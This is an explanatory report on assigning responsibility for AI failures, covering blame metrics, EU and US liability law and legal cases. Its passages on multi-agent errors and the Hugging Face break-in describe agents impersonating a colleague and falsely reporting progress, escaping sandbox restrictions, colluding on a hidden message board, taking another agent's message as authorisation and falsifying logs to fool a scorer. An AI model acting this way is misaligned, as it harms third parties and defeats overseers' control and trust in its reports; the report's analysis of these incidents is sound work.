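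Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, and looked instead for the point where the error first entered. It usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, the error began before the step that people had labelled decisive.

In one example from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone who read only the end of the log would blame a colleague for not answering.

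An investigation can correctly identify one step as decisive and another as the origin of the error. In the lender's case, the officer's signature might be the decisive step, since a different decision there would have prevented the refusal, but the error began with the summary. An investigator who stopped at the signature would question the officer but not the engineers.

Wang and colleagues also sort errors by kind, which helps trace them from the software to the people responsible. They separate a brief that the agent could not have known was defective from a fact the agent made up or a record it misread. A defective brief points to whoever wrote it, while a made-up fact points to whoever chose the model and decided how to check its work.

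Some failures are not caused by any agent. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs that used a hand-built team, the model provider's content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators attributed 21 of those failures to a different agent. The lender could have a similar fault if its scoring service stopped responding and the loan system filled in a default score. The person to question would be whoever chose that default.

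The finding about content filters comes from a text search of the raw logs. The findings about where errors began are less certain because they rely on an AI model's reading, and the model rated its confidence as high in only 38 of the 95 cases. Tools like this can help an investigator decide where to look first, but she should check the answer against the original records before naming anyone.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

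An investigation often finds several causes. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to score them in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A cause's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause alone would change the outcome. Anything that is not a cause scores zero.

| Situation | k | Score for each cause |
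|---|---|---|
| The agent drops the word and the officer misses it; getting either right would have prevented the refusal | 0 | 1 |
| The name check and the income check are both faulty, and either fault alone would have caused the refusal | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three checks are faulty, and any one fault would have been enough | 2 | 1/3 |
| A committee of 11 votes unanimously to refuse, when a majority would do | 5 | 1/6 |

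In the first situation, the model error and the missed review were both necessary for the failure, so each scores 1. In the second, correcting the name check would make a difference only after one other change, correcting the income check, so the name check scores 1/2. In the committee, five other members would have to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result.

Each score measures how closely the outcome depended on one cause, so someone can score 1 without having done anything wrong. The two scores in the first row add up to 2, so they are not shares of a total and a court could not use them to divide damages. Scores also fall as the number of faults rises. A lender with three bad checks has a worse process than a lender with one, but each of its checks gets a lower score.

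Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what a person knew before acting. List the situations she thought possible, and multiply the probability she gave each one by the degree of responsibility she would have in it. The sum is her degree of blame:

blame = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

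Suppose the officer had good reason to think that opening the bureau's report would change the outcome in only one in a hundred ordinary files. Her degree of blame for signing the refusal without opening it is 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. For the file with two dates of birth, she should have put the chance much higher, perhaps at 50%, so her degree of blame is 0.5. Her degree of responsibility is 1 in both cases if opening the report would have prevented the refusal.

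This seems to favour people who avoid finding things out. The head of consumer lending might never have asked how the agent shortened records, and so never suspected a problem. Chockler and Halpern note that an assessor can use what a person should have known instead of what she knew, as a court might with a doctor who had not read about a drug's side effects. Somebody still has to decide what a competent head of lending would have asked, because the formula doesn't determine that. It also leaves out how serious the harm was and how hard the check would have been.

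### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether they can exploit software flaws. They were not supposed to contact one another or access the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. No person told them to attack another company. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lets readers compare what the agents did with what staff knew.

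| Date | Events | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw signs of both |
| 5 July | After agents overloaded a shared system, the security team opened an incident; tests later resumed on the rebuilt system | The leaders of the response did not know about the message board |
| 8–12 July | Agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not know |
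| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Staff had not yet linked it to their own agents |
| 19–21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, begin stopping the tests and announce its involvement | Staff made the link on 20 July |

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine part of this. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment and spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

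The researchers could also explain much of why it happened. The instructions had clearly limited the agents to one approved method for each task. But the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken by that method, and agents with an impossible task searched widely for ways to cheat. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

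The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the activity was out of bounds. OpenAI describes one that stopped over whether the activity was allowed, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. It treated the message as authorisation, although no person had given any. A record of permissions therefore has to identify the person who gave each approval, since an entry reading "approved" could have come from another agent.

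Wijk and colleagues could say much less about people. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with the researchers on seven questions to answer. These did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or how the company had investigated. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The removals the researchers noted included some context on how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. They say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

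The records had problems too. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave a time for each action. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified some entries, apparently as small tests of a way to deceive the automated scorer. This is a reason for the lender to log its agent's actions in systems the agent cannot change, such as the loan system and the bureau's own request log.

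The three people had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A larger team with more time could have checked more of the evidence by hand.

OpenAI's own account says more about what people did and failed to do. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not run the monitoring it used on many training runs, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these tests. It had also left out protections that its customers' versions have. It accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals, and has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one.

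The company also says its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That would make the missing monitor a necessary cause, with a score of 1. But OpenAI tested its current system, which it had improved with hindsight, so the July version might have done worse. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and staff had already seen warning signs in May.

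California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

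Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That is a weak answer to the charge of foreseeability, since OpenAI could foresee a problem that every lab has identified. Its better argument is that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. The court, which has not yet ruled, would have to weigh that against what staff saw in May.

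The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August post, OpenAI says its own security alert led it to the agents and it then notified Hugging Face. Dated alerts and messages between the companies should settle this, if the court gets to see them. The attorney general says OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

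Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The suit names two OpenAI organisations and 100 placeholders for defendants it has not identified. In Bovens's terms, California is holding the organisation responsible, so it does not have to prove which employee should have passed on the warning in May.

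No outsider has had enough access to trace the failure to particular decisions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to ask whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and it accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. OpenAI has partly answered that question, reporting that attempts to probe systems beyond the task became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then rewarded them. Staff had chosen what to reward, though they may not have known what behaviour the training was teaching the model.

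### Matthias's responsibility gap

OpenAI calls the agents' actions ones "that no human directed". The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines like this would leave nobody whom people could fairly blame. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. Machines that learn can behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control.
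3. So nobody is responsible for some of what those machines do.
4. Society must therefore stop using them, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

Critics of the first step say that control before the failure can be enough for responsibility. A driver who falls asleep cannot control her car, but she is responsible for the crash if she set off exhausted. Likewise, a company may be unable to predict what an agent will do and still be responsible for running it without a monitor. California's case depends on this reasoning. But the reasoning covers only risks the company knew or should have known about, and a company that took sensible precautions against a small risk might deserve no blame if the harm occurred anyway.

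The second step fits some systems better than others. The lender's scoring model does not learn after the vendor delivers it. Nobody can predict its every mistake, but the lender can measure its error rate and decide whether that is acceptable. An OpenClaw agent is closer to what Matthias had in mind, because it can rewrite the file that describes its own character and aims. One researcher interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues asked whether a developer is still accountable for a model that has been in use for six months, learning by itself. A natural reply is that someone chose to let it keep learning and could have stopped it.

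The third step moves too quickly from "no single person is responsible" to "nobody is responsible". At OpenAI, one team had seen the warning signs, but other people were in charge of the response. Perhaps none of them knew enough to be fully to blame, but the company as a whole had the information and failed to get it to the people who needed it. Even if blaming a company is only a way of speaking, the company can still change how it passes on warnings, explain its failure and pay for the damage.

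The fourth step treats responsibility as a single thing, but Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that there are several possible gaps in responsibility and distinguish a gap in culpability from gaps in accountability. Suppose an investigation found that everyone at the lender had acted reasonably and that the dropped word was a rare fault no sensible test would have caught. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but the lender would still owe the applicant an explanation and a fresh decision.

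Matthias seems right that learning machines will sometimes cause harm for which no individual deserves blame. The Hugging Face break-in is a poor example of this, given the warnings in May and the missing monitor. An organisation that keeps few records can also make people look less to blame than they are, because investigators cannot show that someone was at fault without finding out what that person knew.

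### Can effort remove unaccountability?

Nguyen and colleagues go further than Matthias, claiming that some arrangements make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They identified 20 conditions that do this from 15 papers and 27 interviews, and turned each into a question, such as whether a specific person answers for bad outcomes. Judged by these questions, OpenClaw met 17 of the 20 conditions.

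Hundreds of people contribute to OpenClaw, and it has no designated owner. Its licence disclaims liability at every step from developers to users. When one agent published an attack on a volunteer who maintained a software library, neither its operator nor observers could work out why. The three conditions the researchers did not detect were automation bias, pressure for profit, and claims that the system is too complex to govern.

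The figure of 17 makes the problem look worse than it is. Some of the conditions hold for any software, including the lender's scoring model, since no program is a natural person or can learn from punishment. Others overlap, and the count gives a missing owner the same weight as an unclear law. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may have raised the count. However, they used only three public sources, so the other three conditions may also be present.

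As for effort, the claim applies only while the arrangement stays the same, so it is close to true by definition. Their own scale shows how much room it leaves:

| Accountability is | Example of a condition | What could be done |
|---|---|---|
| Practically achievable | Many people in one organisation share a task and nobody answers for it | Name an owner and keep records |
| Theoretically achievable | A company profits from neglecting accountability | Make penalties larger than the gains |
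| Conceptually unachievable | Software cannot experience punishment | Make a person or company liable regardless of fault, or restrict the system's use |

Nguyen and colleagues place most of their conditions between the two extremes. Even in the last row, only the software cannot be held accountable, and a law can make a person or company answer in its place.

Their claim is stronger if it is about who can make the change. OpenClaw has no central switch, and its licence gives people a permanent right to use the code. If its developers required every agent to carry a verified identity linked to its operator, people could keep running the old version. The volunteer whom the agent attacked could do even less. Websites could refuse accounts to unregistered agents, and legislators could require registration, but both would need a reason to act and a way to detect agents that pose as people.

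A condition can also block one forum and leave another open. No court could have summoned the OpenClaw agent's operator while that person was unidentified. Other programmers could still examine what had happened and criticise it in public. In OpenAI's case, the company that ran the agents is known, but it holds most of the evidence. The METR and Redwood researchers could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them, while a court can order it to hand over the rest.

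## How law divides duties and liability for failures

An investigator can establish that the agent dropped the word "possible" and that nobody at the lender had decided what the agent's summaries should keep. But the refused applicant gets compensation only if the law makes someone liable for the kind of loss she suffered. Regulation alone does not guarantee compensation, because authorities enforce it with fines that go to the state. She needs a legal claim of her own, and what she has to prove depends on whom she sues and what she lost.

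Three companies contributed to the systems behind her refusal. A developer trained the general-purpose language model that the agent runs on, a vendor supplied the scoring model, and the lender built the agent and used both systems. Their legal positions in the EU are roughly as follows.

| Party | Main duty under the AI Act | If the system injures someone | If someone only loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
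| Model developer | Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do | Pays without proof of fault if the model is a defective component | Pays if the person proves fault under national law, which is hard at this distance |
| System provider | Assess, document and monitor the system | Pays without proof of fault if the person proves a defect, damage and the link between them | Pays if the person proves fault under national law |
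| Deployer | Use the system as instructed, monitor it and keep logs | Usually pays only for fault, unless it made or substantially changed the system | Pays for a breach of data protection law unless it proves it was in no way responsible |

### Provider and deployer duties in the AI Act

The AI Act gives most of the duties to the provider of a high-risk system. As the provider, the vendor must manage the scoring model's risks, document how it built and tested the model, and carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the model meets the Act's requirements for its stated purpose.

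The lender's duties as deployer mostly concern how it uses the model. Besides assigning human oversight, Article 26 on the European Commission's website requires it to:

- follow the provider's instructions
- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative enough, as far as it controls that data
- monitor the system, and if it may present a risk, stop using it and tell the provider and the authority
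- keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

The refused applicant complained after eight months, so a deployer that kept logs for only six months would have had none to show the investigator. Lenders covered by EU rules on financial governance must instead keep the logs with their other regulatory records. They can also meet the monitoring duty by following those rules.

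The duty about input data matters most in her case, because the lender's own agent gave the vendor's model a file containing a default that nobody had confirmed. The vendor would certainly point out that its model may have worked as designed.

These duties start to apply to credit scoring in December 2027. A company that breaches them can then be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the Act gives the applicant no right to compensation.

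Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and a company that adapts such a model can become subject to them. The CMS law firm's guide *General-purpose AI models* explains that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses a rough test based on whether the adaptation used at least a third as much computing power as the original training. The lender's engineers only wrote instructions for their agent, so they are far below that threshold.

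### When a deployer becomes a provider

It is much easier to become the provider of a high-risk system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk afterwards
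- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The lender may have done the last of these without noticing when its engineers used a model sold for general office work to evaluate loan applicants. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a similar case in which a company uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. He concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The officer's signature would not change this. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

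So the lender is probably the deployer of the scoring model and both the provider and deployer of the agent. If it has prepared only for a deployer's duties, it has a lot of work to do before the provider's duties apply.

Substantial modification is harder to recognise. Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, then uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of applicants' videos. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. He is less sure about a retailer that only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings, although this can also change the system's risks. The lender's credit manager does much the same when he moves the cut-off score.

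Customers can freely adjust a system's cut-offs if the provider planned for a wide range of them in its conformity assessment. If the provider assessed only one setting, each customer has to worry about the legal effect of a change. The lender should therefore ask what range the assessment covers before it signs the contract. Schnurr wrote his paper for a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and some of these members supported or contributed to the series, but the gaps shown in his examples would trouble small firms at least as much.

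The law leaves a gap when one AI system relies on another's output. In Schnurr's hospital example, a supplier improves a program that predicts surgical risk. A second program, which monitors patients after surgery, uses that prediction to determine when to raise an alarm. The update can make the alarms less reliable even though nobody changed the second program and the update itself was not a substantial modification. There is another gap for agents with broad access to a company's systems. If an office assistant began sorting loan applicants without being told to, it would be hard to say that anyone had changed its purpose, which is the condition Article 25 sets.

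Once a deployer becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer has that role. It must still hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company selling a general-purpose assistant has good reason to include that statement in its terms. The lender could then have all of a provider's duties without any right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them.

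### Liability without fault for defective software

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an app that recommends insulin doses. After an update, it recommends ten times the correct dose, and she ends up in hospital. Under ordinary negligence law, she would have to show that the company had been careless. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), she has to prove only that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

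The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles an old dispute by treating software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It treats the provider of an AI system as the manufacturer. If an app causes harm because it relies on another company's defective model, an injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and whichever one pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Volunteers who publish free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for defects in it.

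A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. For software that learns, judging its safety includes considering what it learns after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is a practical answer to Matthias's responsibility gap, at least for physical injuries, because the patient does not have to find anyone who could have predicted the app's behaviour.

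She may still struggle to prove a defect in software she has never seen inside. The directive helps her in stages. If she presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for its trade secrets, and can require it in a form that she can understand. The court must then presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
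- The app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, such as a requirement to keep logs.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If technical difficulty still makes the case too hard to prove, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The European Parliament and Council add that someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain how the system's inner workings make the case difficult. The company can rebut each presumption, but it then has to bring evidence she could not have produced.

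It also has some complete defences. The most important covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time, though individual countries may remove this defence for certain products. A company can also usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it released the product, unless the defect came from a software update it controlled. The patient's own carelessness can reduce the company's liability, but another person's cannot, so the app's maker would owe her just as much if a pharmacist had overlooked the absurd dose.

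### The harms the directive leaves out

The refused applicant gets almost nothing from these rules. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that people do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. It does not cover pure financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves, which are the typical harms of software that decides who gets a loan, a job or a benefit.

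If a credit refusal made an applicant clinically depressed, she could try to claim for the illness. But she would have to show that the lending tool lacked the *safety* the public expects, and a court might well decide that this standard does not cover the accuracy of credit decisions.

Companies also cannot claim under the directive. It does not clearly cover harm from a system that is still in testing, because a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Hugging Face would face both problems if it brought a claim under the directive over the July break-in.

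The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them later, in which case they count as new.

Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. In summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no publicly known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Austria finished consulting on its draft on 12 November but still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reports that Northern Ireland must also make the change, although the rest of the UK does not have to.

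If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured person normally cannot enforce it against a private manufacturer. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person might be able to sue the government for its delay, but either course is slower than a simple claim against the manufacturer. Even the countries that act on time will differ somewhat. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found differences between national drafts on undiscoverable defects, non-financial damage and disclosure.

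A second directive, the AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered more of the applicant's problem. According to EUbusiness, it would have let individuals and companies claim against anyone whose fault had influenced an AI system's output, for any damage that national law recognised, including discrimination. Claimants would still have had to base their claims on fault, but they would have had similar help with disclosure and proof.

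The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while the centre-right opposed more regulation. One Green member wants the new rules to cover testing and development too.

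### The defence that the AI acted alone

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website. A chatbot there told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Air Canada refused the refund, so he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

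Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether a person or a chatbot had written it. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer reasonable care, the airline had not taken enough care to make the chatbot accurate, and the customer had reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. In February 2024 it ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply.

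*Moffatt* is a weak precedent, since the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the sum was tiny. But its reasoning is ordinary law and would work against most companies that use software to communicate with customers. The decision was also based on fault. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless, so a company with good evidence of careful testing might have had a better defence.

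California has since put the same principle into a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, lists labour unions among the supporters, and the state's chamber of commerce and the technology trade group TechNet among the opponents.

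The statute changes less than this dispute suggests. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. It creates no new claim, so a plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove the elements listed in the California Legislature's *AB 316*: a duty of care, breach, causation and damage. A defendant may still argue that something else caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

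If the refused applicant lived in California, the lender could not argue that its agent had decided by itself to drop the word "possible". It could still argue that she earned too little to qualify anyway, that the credit bureau should never have sent an uncertain match, or that no reasonable lender would have expected an agent to delete a caveat from a credit record. Arguing that nobody could have foreseen what an AI system would do is close to the forbidden defense, and is often more persuasive.

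Unlike the other argument, a claim that the harm was unforeseeable requires the company to discuss what it tested and what warnings it had, which exposes its own conduct to questions. OpenAI would face such questions in California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in.

### A vendor as the employer's agent

In *Moffatt*, the obvious defendant was the company that used the software, but Derek Mobley sued a software supplier, Workday. He filed the case in 2023 and claims that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

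Workday answered that it had never been Mobley's employer or prospective employer. American employment discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, but does not mention software suppliers. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found workers for employers. She let his case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it legally acted on their behalf, because they had allegedly given it the job of deciding whom to reject, which employers traditionally did themselves.

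Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday said that one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, which made it plausible that software had decided. The judge distinguished Workday's software, which allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, from a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter applicants by its own rule. The supplier of a spreadsheet takes no part in the choice. She wrote that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws".

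In May 2025 she allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). A judge considering dismissal assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

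The agency theory matters for vendors everywhere because it bases their liability on the task customers delegate to them. A vendor looks more like a recruiter if its product rejects people, and more like a spreadsheet maker if it supplies a score and leaves the decision to the customer. The theory would not excuse employers, since a principal is generally liable for what its agent does within the agent's authority. It would let a rejected applicant sue the vendor too, which is more useful than suing one employer if the same product has rejected her at a hundred companies.

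### Dividing fault in the Tesla case

In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance feature switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car and the two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

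McGee accepted fault and settled with the victims separately. In their case against Tesla, they argued that the company had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep drivers watching the road, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee alone. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and the company said no car of that time would have prevented the crash.

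In August 2025 a federal jury found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. It attributed 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total Tesla owed to about $243 million. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

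*Benavides* is the clearest example so far of a court dividing blame for over-reliance between a user and a manufacturer. The driver was obviously careless, and his duty to watch the road was much clearer than a loan officer's duty to open a credit report, but the jury still held the manufacturer partly responsible. The jury's percentages don't bind other juries, which could divide the blame differently on the same facts.

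The percentages matter because Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation. Under the new EU directive, a court that found such a car defective would make the manufacturer liable to the victims for the whole loss, $129 million on the jury's figures. The manufacturer could then try to recover McGee's share from him under national law. If the driver has no money, the victims bear the loss of his share in Florida, while the manufacturer bears it in the EU. But a European court would be unlikely to add anything like the $200 million in punitive damages, since most EU countries do not award them.

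### What contracts can and cannot shift

Most disputes about failed software never reach a jury, because the companies have already divided the risk in their contract. The lender's contract with its vendor might use four kinds of term to do this.

| Term | What it does | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The vendor promises a fact, such as an error rate below 3% on a defined type of file | The lender has to prove that the promise was false |
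| Indemnity | The vendor agrees to cover certain claims that other people bring against the lender | It is worthless if the vendor cannot pay or the claim falls under an exclusion |
| Liability cap | The parties limit what the vendor can owe | The lender bears everything above the limit |
| Audit right | The lender may inspect test results, logs and changes to the model | It helps only if the lender uses it |

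Suppose a model update wrongly lowers the scores of people who are paid weekly. The lender refuses 900 applicants it should have accepted, pays them €600 each on average and spends €60,000 on reviewing the files, so it loses €600,000. The vendor has agreed to indemnify the lender for such losses, but the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, or €150,000, so the lender bears the remaining €450,000. A buyer that negotiates hard over the indemnity but ignores the cap may have much less protection than it thinks.

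Suppliers of AI agents can use the same terms to shift losses to their customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses its AI agent causes. The new directive would not prevent this, because it covers harm to people, not lost money. National rules on unfair terms might still protect a consumer.

Contracts can also divide some of the AI Act's duties. If the lender only puts its brand on the vendor's model, the two can agree who performs the provider's duties. A provider and its component suppliers must set out in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get, unless the component is free and open-source. The lender is probably the agent's provider, so it needs such an agreement with the model developer. It may have little room to negotiate, since a large developer can offer every customer the same terms. The Act allows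 the EU's AI Office to publish voluntary template contract terms, which smaller buyers could cite when negotiating.

None of this binds the person the system harms, who never signed the contract. The Product Liability Directive forbids any contract term or national law that would exclude or limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The companies can agree only on which of them bears the cost afterwards. For example, a small software firm can get a manufacturer that uses its code to promise not to seek repayment from it, but the victim may still sue both.

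A contract can harm her indirectly, though. If an unplanned €450,000 bill puts the lender out of business, her claim is against a company with no money. Regulators therefore have a reason to care about liability caps, which otherwise look like a private matter between two businesses.

### The refused applicant's claim

Her best claim in the EU is under data protection law. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, but the lender treated another woman's possible default as hers. If the officer's review was not meaningful, the lender probably also broke the rules on automated decisions. Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage from a breach can claim compensation from the organisation that decided how to use the data. She has to prove the breach, her damage and the link between them. The organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

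The lender cannot meet that test by blaming the officer. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an organisation cannot avoid liability merely by showing that someone working under its authority made the mistake.

Proving the amount may be the hardest part. Suppose she wanted to borrow €10,000 for three years at 8% interest, but after the refusal had to borrow it elsewhere at 14%. Her monthly payment rose from about €313 to €342, so the refusal cost her about €1,020 in total. She would also have to show that the lender would have accepted her if the file had been right, and for that she needs the saved scoring model and the original file. Distress can also count as damage, however minor, but she has to show that she suffered it.

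Few people would go to court for €1,020. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive offers a cheaper remedy. Since 20 November 2026, when a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means, EU countries have had to give applicants the right to get an explanation, give their own view and have the decision reviewed. For this applicant, a quick and honest review could be worth more than a claim for damages, because she might still get the original loan.

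Her claims against the other companies look weak. The credit bureau had marked the match as only "possible", the scoring model correctly scored a false file, and the model developer never dealt with her. If any of them is partly to blame, the lender can pursue it more easily than she can, because the lender has contracts and logs that she lacks.

### Strict or fault-based liability

Strict liability, which applies even when a company has not been careless, and fault-based liability can both encourage sensible precautions. Suppose a vendor expects its model to cause €100,000 of harm a year, and extra tests costing €40,000 would reduce this to €30,000. Skipping the tests would be careless, because they cost less than the €70,000 of harm they prevent, so under a fault rule the vendor would have to pay for that €70,000. Under strict liability, the vendor pays for all the harm whether or not it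 tests, so testing saves it €30,000 overall.

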